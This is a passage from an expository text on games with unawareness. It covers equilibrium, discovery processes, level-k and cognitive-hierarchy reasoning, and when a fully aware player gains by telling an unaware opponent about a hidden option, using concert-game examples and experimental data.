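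The smaller game that Alice thinks Bob sees has two equilibria in pure strategies, a2 with b1 and a1 with b2, and a third in which Bob plays b2 two thirds of the time and b1 otherwise. Alice's best reply is a2 if she expects b1, and a3 if she expects b2 or the mixture. Bob understands how she sees the game, so the requirement makes his belief about her choice correct. The extended equilibria therefore have only two outcomes. Either Bob answers a2 with b1, which gives them 2 each, or he answers a3 with b3, which gives Alice 0 and him 1.

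In Ozbay's model, as Halpern and Rêgo describe it, one player is fully aware and can tell the other about chance events before she acts. Ozbay's awareness equilibrium includes her beliefs about the newly revealed events, which other frameworks leave open.

### The objection from surprise

Equilibrium requires correct beliefs, which players might work out by reasoning about the game. Rêgo and Halpern note that if a game has only one generalized equilibrium, a player can at least calculate the part that lies within her awareness. But Feinberg's example has three extended equilibria, and Alice and Bob cannot work out from the game alone which one they are in.

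Economists more often justify equilibrium by assuming that players have learned what to expect by playing the game many times. Rêgo and Halpern concede that this argument fails with unaware players, since playing the game can make them aware of new moves and so change the game.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper rejected equilibrium for games with unawareness. An equilibrium describes a settled convention, and no convention can exist for a situation that a player has only just discovered. When player II hears about the Mozart concert, he has never before chosen among three concerts with player I. He knows less about player I's habits than Bernheim's native and tourist knew about each other's, and even they couldn't find each other in New York.

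*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) makes the objection precise with a game between an employer and an agent. The employer can do a job herself or delegate it. She knows of two actions the agent might take, and delegating is better for her in either case. The agent also has a third action, which is best for him and which she has never thought of. She delegates, he takes the third action, and she gets 0 while he gets 10.

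Every solution concept for such games predicts this play, including the equilibrium ones. But it can happen only once, because the employer then knows about the third action and does the job herself next time. Calling the first play an equilibrium would suggest a stable pattern of behavior, but this one ends as soon as the players follow it. The same is true in Feinberg's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where once both players have defected in the tenth round, neither can again believe that the other is unaware of defection.

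### Following the discoveries

Schipper responds by modeling what happens after the surprise. He distinguishes learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which she adds possibilities she had never conceived of. Suppose player I keeps quiet and goes to Bach while player II goes to Stravinsky. Each learns that the other did something unexpected, but player II discovers nothing, because he can explain the evening with the two concerts he knows. They can play the same game again with better beliefs, which the employer can't do because her game has changed.

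After each play, Schipper constructs a "discovered version" of the game. It has the same players, trees and payoffs, and players can observe the same things about earlier moves. Only their awareness changes, and each player now sees from the start everything she became aware of during the previous play. A discovery process is the sequence of games that results as players repeatedly play and update their views in this way.

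Every such process ends in a game where play reveals nothing new to the players, which Schipper calls a self-confirming game. Players never forget what they have discovered, so the process can't return to a game it has left, and a finite tree allows only finitely many versions of the game. The employer's game becomes self-confirming after one round.

It then makes sense to look for a self-confirming equilibrium, which must meet three conditions:

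- Each player's awareness stays the same throughout the play.
- Each player plays a best reply to her beliefs at every information set that occurs during play.
- Each player's beliefs about the others fit everything she has observed by the end, and she has held those beliefs from the start.

In ordinary games, self-confirming equilibrium is weaker than Nash equilibrium, because players may be wrong about what would happen at points they never reach. With unaware players, it may not exist. In the employer's original game, best replies lead straight to a discovery, which violates the first condition.

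Schipper's main theorem is that every finite game with unawareness has a discovery process in which players always use strongly rationalizable strategies, and that this process leads to a self-confirming game with a self-confirming equilibrium in such strategies. Schipper uses strong rationalizability during the process because players can't plan their discoveries. To choose the best path through the whole process, they would already have to know what there was to discover.

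The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The same players meet every time, and each cares only about her payoff in the current game. At the end of each game, she learns her own payoff, and she understands what newly discovered outcomes are worth to her. Schipper admits that this last assumption is not always plausible. Röntgen, for example, did not immediately realize that the X-rays he had discovered were harmful.

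Schipper also doesn't model how behavior settles down after discoveries stop, and points instead to existing work on learning in ordinary games. His conditions don't guarantee that players expect each other's views to be stable. In one of his examples, neither player's awareness changes in equilibrium, but player 1 believes that player 2's does.

Similar questions arise when all players move once, at the same time. In *Cognitively Stable Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Static Games with Unawareness*, Sasaki (2015) identifies a conceptual problem with generalized Nash equilibrium in these games. According to Schipper, Sasaki's later work observes that Nash equilibrium may not describe a stable convention there. In *Rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium in static games with unawareness*, Kobayashi and Sasaki (2024) study a concept that combines rationalizability with a steady state.

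A test of this kind separates the two outcomes that extended equilibrium allows in Feinberg's example. If Alice plays a2 and Bob plays b1, both get the payoff of 2 they expected. Because Alice never plays a3, she has no reason to doubt her belief that Bob is unaware of it. If she plays a3 and he plays b3, she gets 0 when she expected at least 3, so she has to give up that belief after the first play. The second outcome, which is worse for both players, is therefore unstable, while the first can last even though Alice is still wrong about what Bob knows.

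### Can silence last?

Repeated play need not make everyone aware of everything. In the concert game, suppose that player I doesn't mention the Mozart concert and both players go to Bach. She gets 3 and he gets 1. Player II expected to meet her there, so nothing surprises him, and he still knows of only two concerts. Player I expects him at Bach again, so she expects 3 if she keeps quiet and 2 if she tells him. Player II could get 6 if he knew about the Mozart concert, but he doesn't know to ask about it. They can therefore go to Bach together forever. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, and both players' strategies are strongly rationalizable.

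If player I tells him even once, he will remember the concert. From then on, Mozart is his best choice whether or not she mentions it, so they meet there every time and she gets 2. (To model these later evenings, we have to let him choose Mozart after silence as well, which the original tree doesn't.)

In the hidden-action game, by contrast, player I can't keep player II unaware of Mozart if she goes there and he learns his own payoff. She gets 4 there, while he goes to Bach and gets 0. In the game as he sees it, Bach always gives him 1, so he can explain the 0 only with a fuller view of the game, and the only fuller view in the model includes Mozart. Next time both go to Mozart, where she gets 2 and he gets 6.

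The assumption that players care only about the current game matters a lot here. If player I were more patient, she could keep quiet and go to *Bach* with player II. She would get 3 instead of 4, but he would get the 1 he expects and discover nothing. If they meet twice, she can go to *Bach* first and *Mozart* second for a total of 7, while going to *Mozart* both times gives her 4 and then 2, for a total of 6. The advantage of hiding the concert grows with more meetings.

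Schipper's framework can handle a fixed number of meetings by treating them as one long game, in which players do look ahead. His example shows that a player may want to reveal a move early. It resembles Ann's choice between $20 and the coordination game, except that she faces it twice and Ben doesn't know at first that she has an alternative, so giving it up would tell him nothing. Taking the alternative the first time, so that he becomes aware of it, is strongly rationalizable for her. The second time she passes it up, and he can then infer that she is aiming for her favorite outcome.

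Players can also stay unaware when another player would like to tell them. In another of Schipper's examples, player 1 has a move that would lead to the best outcome for both. Player 2 is unaware of it, and she can make it only if he first chooses an action that looks bad to him. He never chooses that action, so he never discovers her move, and the game gives her no way to tell him. If he chose the action by mistake, he would discover the better outcome. The views of the game that persist therefore depend on how rationally people played.

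A player who suspects he is missing something may also experiment. Schipper discusses a game in which player B can stop and give both players 4, or continue and make a safe choice that he thinks will give them 3. Continuing could reveal a move by player A that is better for both, but an unsuspecting B stops. If he suspects there is "something" worth finding, he may continue and discover it. A suspicion can last in a self-confirming equilibrium only if the player decides not to investigate it further.

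### First meetings and settled habits

Equilibrium is easier to justify when players have had time to learn from experience and play has stopped revealing new moves. In the concert game, it then rules out the outcome in which player I goes to Bach alone, which strong rationalizability allows. It doesn't determine whether the players will end up at Bach or at Mozart, because that depends on what happened in their first few meetings.

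Equilibrium may also make sense when the unaware players are new each time. Rêgo and Halpern suggest thinking of a separate population for each pairing of a player with a view of the game, with one member of each drawn to play once. A seller who meets a different customer every day can learn how unaware customers behave, even if every customer discovers something by playing. The seller's beliefs can therefore be accurate for the same reason as in any other equilibrium. This argument is weaker for the customer, who has no experience of what sellers usually leave out. Schipper avoids populations because players would have to keep track of how awareness is distributed in them.

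Rationalizability is usually the better guide to the act of disclosure. Player I can introduce player II to the Mozart concert only once, and a game in which she does so is never self-confirming, because he will know about the concert next time. When he hears of it, he has no experience of similar evenings to draw on, so he can only reason about what a sensible person in her position would be trying to achieve. She has to predict what he will conclude without having seen him in this situation before.

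## Level-k reasoning with limited awareness

Strong rationalizability takes four rounds to solve the car version of the concert game, and prudent rationalizability takes five to solve the announcer game. Most of Nagel's guessers seemed to reason through fewer rounds.

Heifetz and colleagues note that each round gives its own prediction, so if people stop reasoning early, the analyst can stop early too. In the concert game, however, no number of rounds determines where an unaware player II goes, while level-k reasoning does so by specifying what a level-1 player expects.

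### Explaining a surprise by a lower level

Economists developed level-k thinking for games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. In a game played over time, a level-2 player may see a move that no level-1 player would make, and the usual definition doesn't specify what she should then believe.

Schipper and Zhou fill this gap with strong level-k thinking. The analyst first fixes a belief for each player at each of her information sets, usually that the opponents choose at random. A level-1 player plays a best reply to these beliefs. For k ≥ 2, a level-k player forms her belief at an information set in this way:

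- She finds the highest level below k at which her opponents could have made the moves that led there, and she is certain that they are at that level.
- If no level from 1 to k − 1 fits, she goes back to the belief of a level-1 player.

Her strategy must be rational at every information set, given these beliefs. As under strong rationalizability, she assumes her opponents reason at the highest level consistent with their moves, but always at a level below her own. If a level-4 player sees a move that only a level-1 player would make, she treats her opponent as level 1 from then on. She may then play as a level-2 player would, although she can reason further.

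The starting belief can affect the prediction more than this search for a good explanation. Suppose Ann chooses between a sure $20 and a coordination game with Ben, in which she gets $30 at her favorite outcome and $10 at his. If she expects Ben to choose at random, the coordination game is worth at most $15 to her, so level-1 Ann takes the $20. Level-1 Ben expects random play from her and aims for his own favorite. If Ann gives up the $20, level-2 Ben cannot explain it, because level-1 Ann would have taken the money. He goes back to expecting random play and still aims for his own favorite. Level-2 Ann expects at most $10 from the coordination game, so she also takes the $20, and the same happens at every higher level. Strong rationalizability instead predicts that Ann gives up the $20, because Ben can explain that move by her hope for $30.

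If the sure amount drops to $14, level-1 Ann prefers the coordination game and aims for her favorite outcome. Level-2 Ben can therefore explain why she gave up the money, and he aims for the same outcome. Level-2 Ann still takes the $14, because she expects level-1 Ben to aim for his own favorite. From level 3 on, Ann gives up the money and they meet at her favorite outcome. Strong rationalizability predicts this result for both amounts.

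Schipper and Zhou use two games with the same structure, in which the prediction switches when the sure payoff passes 2.5. They conclude that neither concept refines the other, unlike in games where everyone moves at once. The prediction's sensitivity to small changes in payoffs is a problem in the laboratory, because experimenters control how much money participants get but not how much participants value it.

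It also affects disclosure. If $20 is at stake, the starting belief is random play, and Ben has never heard of the coordination game, he would not work out why Ann told him about it, and Ann does not disclose it at any level of reasoning.

### What second movers infer

Schipper and Zhou reanalyze three experiments on games like Ann and Ben's: Cooper and colleagues (1993), Balkenborg and Nagel (2016), with 154 participants, and Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), with 230. The table gives percentages of choices.

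| | Cooper and colleagues | Balkenborg and Nagel | Evdokimov and Rustichini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First mover takes the sure payoff** | 20% | 88% | 62% |
| **First mover gives it up and aims for her favorite outcome** | 78% | 2% | 36% |
| **Second mover aims for the first mover's favorite outcome** | 92% | 57% | 78% |

In the game that Cooper and colleagues used, strong level-k thinking and strong rationalizability make the same predictions from level 3 on, and most choices fit them. Schipper and Zhou take this as evidence that only 8% of second movers failed to use forward induction. The true share may be higher, because a level-2 player who infers nothing from the first move would make the same choice as the other 92%.

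The two later games are like Ann's choice with $20 at stake. Strong level-k thinking, starting from random play, predicts that first movers take the sure payoff and that second movers, if they get to move, aim for their own favorite outcome. Strong rationalizability predicts the reverse in both roles. First movers mostly behaved as level-k thinking predicts, and second movers mostly as strong rationalizability predicts. Schipper and Zhou suggest that expecting random play from a stranger is natural, but less so after you have seen her move.

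In Balkenborg and Nagel's data, however, the second movers' inference was usually wrong. About 12% of first movers' choices gave up the sure payoff, and only about a sixth of those aimed for the first mover's favorite outcome. A listener who asks why someone told him about a new move may likewise credit her with a plan she never had. (These participants played 50 rounds with changing partners, so some of their beliefs probably came from experience.)

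### Expecting a mixture of levels

A level-3 player who is certain that everyone else is at level 2 is making a strong assumption. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k thinking, she allows for all the lower levels. If p(j) is the true share of players at level j, a level-k player believes that an opponent is at level j, for any j below k, with probability

p(j) / [p(0) + p(1) + … + p(k − 1)].

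She is right about the relative numbers of less sophisticated players but leaves out everyone at her own level or above.

Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, extend this model to games played over time. Players update their beliefs about each other's levels by Bayes' rule after every move. Suppose that in the car version of the concert game, a level-2 player II initially thinks player I is at level 0 with probability 0.4 and at level 1 with probability 0.6. A level-0 player I keeps the car half the time, and a level-1 player I always keeps it. If she keeps it, he lowers the probability of level 0 to 0.25. If she lends it, he is certain that she is at level 0. Because a level-0 player might make any move, he never gives a move zero probability, so Lin and Palfrey need no special rule for updating beliefs after a move that was thought impossible.

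Schipper and Zhou think the two approaches suit different situations. Knowing the true proportions of the lower levels is a little like being in equilibrium, and players might learn them from experience. In a new situation, strong level-k thinking may be the better description. Disclosing an unknown move creates such a situation, at least for the player who hears of it.

Both approaches depend heavily on what they assume about level 0. Lin and Palfrey defend random choice on the grounds that the analyst can apply it to every game in the same way. But "at random" can mean several things. In a centipede game, two players take turns either to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot, or to pass. Suppose each has up to three turns. If a level-0 player randomizes turn by turn, he takes at his first turn with probability one half. If he randomly picks a plan in advance (take at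 the first turn, the second, the third, or never), the probability is one quarter. More sophisticated players expect more passing when level 0 picks a plan in advance, so they pass for longer.

Lin and Palfrey therefore predict that such games end earlier when people play them turn by turn. They check this against an experiment by García-Pola and colleagues with four centipede games. Turn-by-turn play ended earlier in all three games where the model predicts a difference, but not in the fourth, where it predicts none.

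In *Reduced Strategies and Cognitive Hierarchies in the Extensive and Normal Form* (2023, last revised March 2026), Battigalli attributes the whole effect to the way level 0 randomizes. In his simplest example, player 1 can end the game with 2 for each player or hand over to player 2, who can earn 7 for both by making two right choices in a row. Any mistake gives both 0. A player 2 who chooses at random gets both choices right with probability one quarter, so handing over is worth 1.75 and a level-1 player 1 ends the game. If player 2 instead makes a single choice among three options (both right, the second one wrong, or the first one wrong), the probability of success rises to one third. Handing over is then worth about 2.33, so a level-1 player 1 hands over, even though only the way the options are divided up has changed.

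Battigalli also notes that this problem disappears if each of a player's plans of action corresponds to the same number of full strategies. The car version of the concert game meets this condition. Each of player I's six plans corresponds to three strategies, which differ only in what she would have done after her other opening move, and player II never moves twice on the same path. Choosing at random among moves, strategies or plans is therefore equivalent in this version.

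### Failing to imagine a deeper thinker

A level-k player never considers that her opponent might think as far ahead as she does. In *Stepwise Thinking in Strategic Games with Incomplete Information*, Nielsen (2010) treats this as a kind of unawareness. His step-0 players don't think strategically and have no conception of the facts that determine payoffs. Step-1 players have beliefs about those facts and about step-0 opponents, step-2 players also have beliefs about step-1 opponents, and so on. A step-k player has no belief at all about opponents at step k or above.

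The usual models instead have her assign such opponents probability zero. Nielsen objects that assigning probability zero could also describe someone who has considered them and ruled them out, which doesn't fit the idea that a mind doesn't understand its own limits. He proves that his version has the properties theorists expect of unawareness. The impossibility result of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini doesn't apply, because it assumes that players know everything that is true in every state, and his players need not.

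But player I can make player II aware of the Mozart concert by mentioning it, and she can't remove a limit on his reasoning that way. Nielsen's players keep their beliefs even in games that require more thinking than they can do. If player I told such a player that she thinks further ahead than he does, he still couldn't work out what she would do.

Liu and Ziegler find "level 2" ambiguous, so their model separates a player's level, which describes only her beliefs about other people, from the number of steps she can reason. They study games in which two players move once, at the same time. In their main model, everyone can reason without limit. A level-3 player behaves as she does because she is certain that her opponent is at level 2, and she might change her mind if she had evidence to the contrary. The model can also include a limit on reasoning. A player who has level-3 beliefs but can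 reason only two steps may then make any choice that survives two rounds of rationalizability.

They also consider level-k thinking when we assume only that each player believes her opponent is at some lower level, and leave level 0 unspecified. At every level, however high, the possible choices are then exactly those that are a best reply to some belief. These are the choices that survive the first round of rationalizability, so higher levels rule out nothing more. In the two-concert game that an unaware player II sees, he might therefore go to either concert at any level, unless the analyst specifies what level 0 does.

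### Both limits in the concert game

Level-k thinking appears to have no published definition for games in which players are unaware of some moves. Schipper reviews the solution concepts for such games in the April 2026 version of his paper on conditional dominance and lists only kinds of equilibrium and rationalizability.

The nearest precedents concern how players describe their options to themselves. Bacharach and Stahl (2000), in *Variable-Frame Level-n Theory*, combine levels of reasoning with "frames", the sets of concepts that players use to tell actions apart. In their model, a player who doesn't notice a difference between two actions has one option where a player who notices it has two. Charness and Sontuoso (2022), in *The Doors of Perception*, study people who try to pick the same visual object as a partner when they may be aware of different attributes of the objects. They allow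 players who were unaware of some attributes to think about new frames, but they use a form of rationalizability rather than level-k reasoning. Schipper and Woo also come close, using finite rounds of prudent rationalizability to represent how far voters reason.

The following calculation is illustrative, not a published result. It applies Schipper and Zhou's definition to the two trees of the concert game and assumes that a level-0 player chooses at random among the moves in the tree that player sees. Player I gets 3 if the players meet at Bach, 2 at Mozart and 1 at Stravinsky. Above level 0, player II goes to Mozart whenever he hears about it, because it is his best choice whatever player I does.

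If a level-1 player I tells player II about Mozart, she expects him to go to each of the three concerts with probability one third. Her best choice is then Bach, with an expected payoff of 1. If she doesn't tell him, he has only two concerts to choose from, and her expected payoff from Bach is 1.5, so she keeps quiet. A level-1 player II who hears nothing expects her to choose Bach or Stravinsky with equal probability, so he goes to Stravinsky, which gives him an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with 0.5 from Bach.

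A level-2 player I expects an unaware player II to go to Stravinsky. She expects a payoff of 1 if she stays silent and 2 if she tells him, so she tells him. A level-2 player II who hears nothing assumes that player I is level-1 and also knows of only two concerts. He expects her to go to Bach, so he goes there too.

At level 3, player I expects an unaware player II to go to Bach. She expects a payoff of 3 if she stays silent and 2 if she tells him, so she stays silent. A level-3 player II who hears nothing believes he is playing the two-concert game against a level-2 player I. She would go to Stravinsky because she expects a level-1 player II to go there, so he goes there too.

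**Level 4.** Player I faces the same numbers as at level 2, so she tells him. The pattern repeats from there.

| Level | Value of silence to player I | Value of telling | What she does | Where player II goes if he hears nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.5 | 1 | Keeps quiet, goes to Bach | Stravinsky |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | Tells him, goes to Mozart | Bach |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | Keeps quiet, goes to Bach | Stravinsky |
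| **4** | 1 | 2 | Tells him, goes to Mozart | Bach |

So deeper reasoning doesn't make player I steadily more open or more secretive. Oskar Morgenstern described this kind of cycle in 1928 with the example of Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty, who each try to guess whether the other will travel on to Dover or stop on the way.

All the moves in the table are also possible under strong rationalizability. However, at level 1 player I keeps quiet because she thinks player II would probably ignore the Mozart concert if she told him about it, and the second round of strong rationalizability rules out that belief.

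In the car version, the cycle ends. The first two levels of player I do the same as before, with lending the car in place of telling. If player I keeps the car, level-3 player II knows that level 2 would have lent it, so he concludes that she is level 1 and going to Bach, and he goes there too. Every higher level of player II also goes to Bach, so from level 3 on she keeps the car and they meet there, as strong rationalizability predicts. In the concert game, an unaware player II doesn't know that player I chose not to tell him, so he can't infer her level from that choice. His belief about her keeps changing with his level because nothing she does in the game he sees can correct it.

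The table depends on how level-0 players behave. Suppose a level-0 player II always goes to a concert he has just heard about, and otherwise tosses a coin. Telling him is worth 2 to a level-1 player I, so she tells him, and nothing changes at higher levels. More generally, if he goes to Mozart with probability m after hearing about it and splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two concerts, she tells him when m exceeds 3/4.

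Suppose instead that level-0 players go to their own favorite concert. Player I goes to Bach, and player II goes to Mozart if he knows about it and to Stravinsky if he doesn't. A level-1 player I now tells him about Mozart, because she would get only 1 by keeping quiet. A level-1 player II who hears nothing follows her to Bach. A level-2 player I therefore keeps quiet, a level-3 player I tells him, and the pattern is reversed. An observer who sees player I keep quiet can't tell whether her level is odd or even without knowing which level-0 behavior her reasoning starts from.

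Unawareness makes it harder to avoid specifying how a level-0 player behaves, because disclosure can change that behavior. If level-0 players choose uniformly at random, mentioning one new concert lowers the probability that a level-0 player II goes to Bach from one half to one third. If player I listed two separate Mozart performances, the probability would fall to one quarter. This is Battigalli's problem of how to divide up the options, except that here player I divides them.

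In the hidden-action game, level 0 matters much less. Bach strictly dominates Stravinsky in the game an unaware player II sees, so he goes to Bach at every level from 1 up. If level 0 chooses at random, a level-1 player I expects 3 from staying silent and about 2.67 from telling him about the hidden action. From level 2 on, she expects 4 from silence and 2 from telling him, as under strong rationalizability. She therefore stays silent at every level from 1 up.

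In the concert game, player I does better by keeping quiet only if the player II she meets is at an even level. If half the unaware players she might meet are at level 1 and half at level 2, silence followed by Bach gives her 1.5 on average, while telling them gives her 2. In the cognitive hierarchy model, player I averages over her opponents' possible levels in this way. Suppose the levels follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, and level 0 chooses at random. At level 1, she still keeps quiet because she expects only level-0 opponents. At level 2, she tells him, because that is worth 1.47 and silence is worth 0.80. At level 3, the values are 1.63 and 1.34, so she tells him, as she does at every higher level. The circle can persist under other distributions. With a mean of 4, she keeps quiet again at level 3 (1.96 against 1.90), because she expects most of the unaware players she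 meets to be at level 2 and go to Bach.

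## What decides whether telling the other player pays

Rationalizability, equilibrium and level-k thinking can give different predictions of what player II will do, both if player I keeps quiet and if she tells him. But once she has a forecast for each case, she makes the same comparison under all three.

Let V(f) be the highest expected payoff player I can get from any of her own moves when her forecast of player II's choice is f. Write f₀ for her forecast if he stays unaware and f₁ for her forecast if she tells him, and let c be what telling costs her in time or money. Telling pays if

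V(f₁) − c > V(f₀).

Player I knows the whole game and can choose from the same concerts whether or not she tells the other player, so V is the same function on both sides. Telling him can therefore help her only by changing what she expects him to do. In the hidden-action game, V(f₀) is 4 and V(f₁) is 2, so she doesn't tell him.

### A family of concert games

Suppose player I gets a payoff of x > 0 from meeting player II at the Mozart concert, and the other payoffs of the concert game stay the same. If she tells him about Mozart, he goes there and she joins him, which gives her x. If she doesn't tell him, he goes to Bach with probability p and to Stravinsky otherwise, so her expected payoff is 3p from going to Bach and 1 − p from going to Stravinsky. If telling him doesn't itself reduce her payoff, she does better by telling him when x exceeds the larger of 3p and 1 − p.

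The last three columns of the table show how much player I gains by telling the other player, for three values of x. If the number is negative, she should keep quiet.

| p | Value of silence | x = 0.5 | x = 2 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| **0.25** | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| **0.5** | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| **0.75** | 2.25 | −1.75 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| **1** | 3 | −2.5 | −1 | 1 |

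When x = 2, this is the original concert game, and her decision depends on p. When x = 4, she tells him regardless of what she believes, and when x = 0.5, she never tells him.

Silence is worth least at p = 0.25, where Bach and Stravinsky give her the same expected payoff. It is worth more as she grows surer which of the two concerts player II will attend, so she is less likely to tell a predictable player II about Mozart. Take x = 1.8 and p = 0.5. Silence is worth 1.5, so she tells him. Now suppose he always posts his plans online before she chooses a concert. If she keeps quiet, she can follow him to either one, which gives her 3 half the time and 1 the other half. Silence is then worth 2, so she no longer tells him, although p is still 0.5.

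In these games, telling player II about Mozart also makes him predictable, because Mozart is his best choice whatever player I does. In other games, a new option could equally make the opponent harder to predict, which would be a reason not to mention it.

Meeting at Mozart is worth 2 to player I in both the original concert game and the hidden-action game. She may tell the other player in the concert game, where she gives up a gamble on Bach, but she never tells him in the hidden-action game, where she would give up a guaranteed 4. Sometimes the new move is bad for her, like the one that could lose her 100, and then a little caution is enough to keep her quiet.

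### Without knowing what she believes

An outside observer seldom knows p, but Sasaki's *Knowledge Transfer as a Rational Choice* works out what we can still conclude without it. In this model, player 1 knows the whole game, while player 2 knows a smaller one and thinks everyone sees that same game. Before they move simultaneously, player 1 can tell player 2 about some of the missing actions, at a cost c. Player 2 then chooses a rationalizable action in the game he now sees.

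For each message player 1 might send, including silence, we calculate her best expected payoff under every belief about the other player's rationalizable actions and note the highest and lowest of these payoffs. Sasaki proves that a message can be rational for her exactly when its highest payoff is at least as large as the lowest payoff of every alternative.

In the family of concert games, player I can expect between 0.75 and 3 if she stays silent and exactly x − c if she tells the other player. She always tells him if x − c is above 3 and never does if it is below 0.75. In between, either choice can be rational.

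Sasaki's example sets x at 4 and varies c, the cost of telling. Telling is her only rational choice while c is below 1. Keeping quiet and going to Bach is also rational once c reaches 1, and so is keeping quiet and going to Stravinsky once c reaches 3. Sasaki says telling stops being rational at a cost of 10/3, but the condition he proves gives 13/4, since at any higher cost telling brings her less than 0.75.

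Sasaki also shows that choosing the message with the best worst-case payoff is always rational in this sense. In the original concert game, her worst-case payoff is 2 if she tells him and 0.75 if she doesn't, so she tells him if she follows this rule. When she could lose 100 from the new move, she doesn't tell him under the same rule.

In the model, player 2 doesn't ask why player 1 told him. Sasaki points out that this makes no difference in the concert game, because Mozart is player 2's best choice whatever player 1's reasons were, but that it could matter in other games.

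### Telling him about a move only she can make

Player I's reasons do matter in a variant that Sasaki uses to discuss whether player II should believe what he hears. Only player I can go to the Mozart concert, which player II is unaware of, and she gets a payoff of 2 there wherever he goes.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Mozart** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

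If player II hears about the Mozart concert, he can see that player I won't go to Stravinsky, which is worth at most 1 to her. Going to Stravinsky would then give him nothing, while Bach gives him 1 if she turns up. A cautious player II therefore goes to Bach, where she joins him and gets 3, so she gains by telling him about Mozart even though she doesn't go to it.

An incautious player II might be certain that player I is going to Mozart. Both of his concerts would then give him 0, so he might go to either. But suppose telling him lowers her payoff slightly, say by 0.1. She could have had 2 by keeping quiet and going to Mozart, so it would make no sense to tell him and then go to Mozart for 1.9. She must be hoping to meet him at Bach for 2.9. Player II can follow this argument because, once he has heard about Mozart, he sees the game tree in which she could have kept quiet. He therefore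 goes to Bach even if he is incautious. This is forward induction again, and it works here because telling him lowers her payoff.

A similar announcement would hurt player I in the hidden-action game. Suppose player II learned about the Mozart concert but couldn't attend it. Mozart is player I's best choice whatever he does, so he would expect her to go there. He would switch from Bach to Stravinsky and get 3 instead of 0, and she would get 2 instead of 4. Telling him would reveal her plan, and he could respond to it even though he couldn't choose Mozart himself.

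Player II may also doubt that the concert exists. In Sasaki's variant, player I would want him to believe in it even if she had made it up, because he would go to Bach if he believed her. Sasaki compares this to a country at war announcing a new weapon, and notes that Feinberg discussed the problem in 2008 with a similar example. Player II has less reason to doubt her when she tells him about a concert he can attend himself, since he can look it up.

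Some statements can be made only if they are true. Suppose player II knows about the Mozart concert, but player I believes that II has never thought of it. If he tells her "I know there is a Mozart concert," she has to believe him, because nobody could say this without having thought of the concert.

### Telling part of the truth

When player II is unaware of n actions, player I can choose which of them to mention, so she has up to 2ⁿ possible messages. The test compares each message with all the others.

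Suppose that in the original concert game player II is also unaware of a Haydn concert, and that going to it would give him 7 whatever player I does. If he goes, she gets 0.5 if she meets him there and 0 if she goes anywhere else. Let p be 0.5.

| What she tells him about | Where he goes | Her best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Bach or Stravinsky | 1.5 |
| **Mozart** | Mozart | 2 |
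| **Haydn** | Haydn | 0.5 |
| **Mozart and Haydn** | Haydn | 0.5 |

She tells him about Mozart but not Haydn. If a rule required her to tell him everything or nothing, she would tell him nothing and go to Bach. He would then get 1 or 0 instead of 6, so a rule meant to protect him from partial disclosure would leave him worse off.

He can ask himself why she mentioned Mozart, but Sasaki observes that he can't draw any conclusion that involves something he is still unaware of. At most he might suspect that she has left "something" out, like the suspicious player in the example by Heifetz and colleagues.

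### What he would pay to know

In the hidden-action game, telling player II lowers player I's payoff by 2 and raises his by 6, so their joint payoff rises from 4 to 8. If he paid her more than 2 and less than 6 for telling him, both would be better off than if she stayed silent. The same is true in every concert game with positive x, where telling gives the players a total of 6 + x and silence gives them at most 4. In the original game, a payment just above 1 would persuade player I to tell him even if she were certain of meeting him at Bach.

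Player II can't offer to pay to be told. As Meier and Schipper note in the 2023 version of *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*, his game tree leaves out even the option of not telling him. So he doesn't know that anyone has information to sell, or what that information is.

Player I knows both, but selling is awkward for her too. He no longer needs to pay once she has described the concert, but if she asks for the money first, he has no reason to think she is offering anything.

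She might get around this with an agreement about payoffs that doesn't mention concerts. In the hidden-action game, she could ask him to promise her 3 if his payoff that evening turns out to be above 1. He expects exactly 1, so he expects to owe her nothing. She then tells him about the Mozart concert, and they meet there. After the payment she has 5 and he has 3, whereas if she had stayed silent she would have 4 and he would have 0. The agreement works only if both can observe his payoff. He might find the request so odd that he starts to wonder what she knows.

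A player who suspects that his view of the game is incomplete can ask. In Sasaki's example, player II tells player I that he knows of the Bach and Stravinsky concerts and asks whether she knows of any other. She had assumed that he already knew about Mozart, so it had not occurred to her to tell him. The question surprises her, and she is glad to answer because meeting at Mozart is the best outcome for both. An observer who had seen only her silence could easily have mistaken it for strategy. In the hidden-action game, though, she would do better to answer no, as long as he believed her.

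### Would guilt make her tell him?

So far player I has cared only about her own payoff. Nielsen and Sebald (2011), in *Unawareness in Dynamic Psychological Games*, model players who also feel guilt or want to return kindness. They find that unawareness affects such players in many ways, because it changes their beliefs about each other's intentions and expectations. What players tell each other about the possible courses of the game therefore matters strategically.

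Suppose player I feels a simple form of guilt in the hidden-action game: she loses g for every unit by which player II's payoff falls short of what he expected. If she keeps quiet and goes to Mozart, he expects 1 and gets 0, so she ends up with 4 − g. If she keeps quiet and goes to Bach, he gets the 1 he expected, and she gets 3. Telling him still gives her only 2. When g is above 1, guilt makes her go to Bach with him. However strong her guilt is, she never tells him about Mozart, because he doesn't expect a payoff of 6 that he has never imagined.

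For guilt to make her tell him, she would have to feel guilty about what he could have had. If she measured his shortfall from 6, silence would be worth 4 − 6g to her at Mozart and 3 − 5g at Bach, and she would tell him for any g above one third.

### Can it hurt to become aware?

A person who becomes aware of a new possibility keeps all her old options, so if she acts alone and judges the possibility correctly, she can't lose on average by knowing about it. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) measures how much she gains.

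A farmer is equally likely to face a wet year or a dry year. If she prepares for only one kind, she earns 2 in that kind of year and nothing in the other. She can also choose a mixed plan that earns y in every year, where y is between 1 and 2 and depends on her land and equipment.

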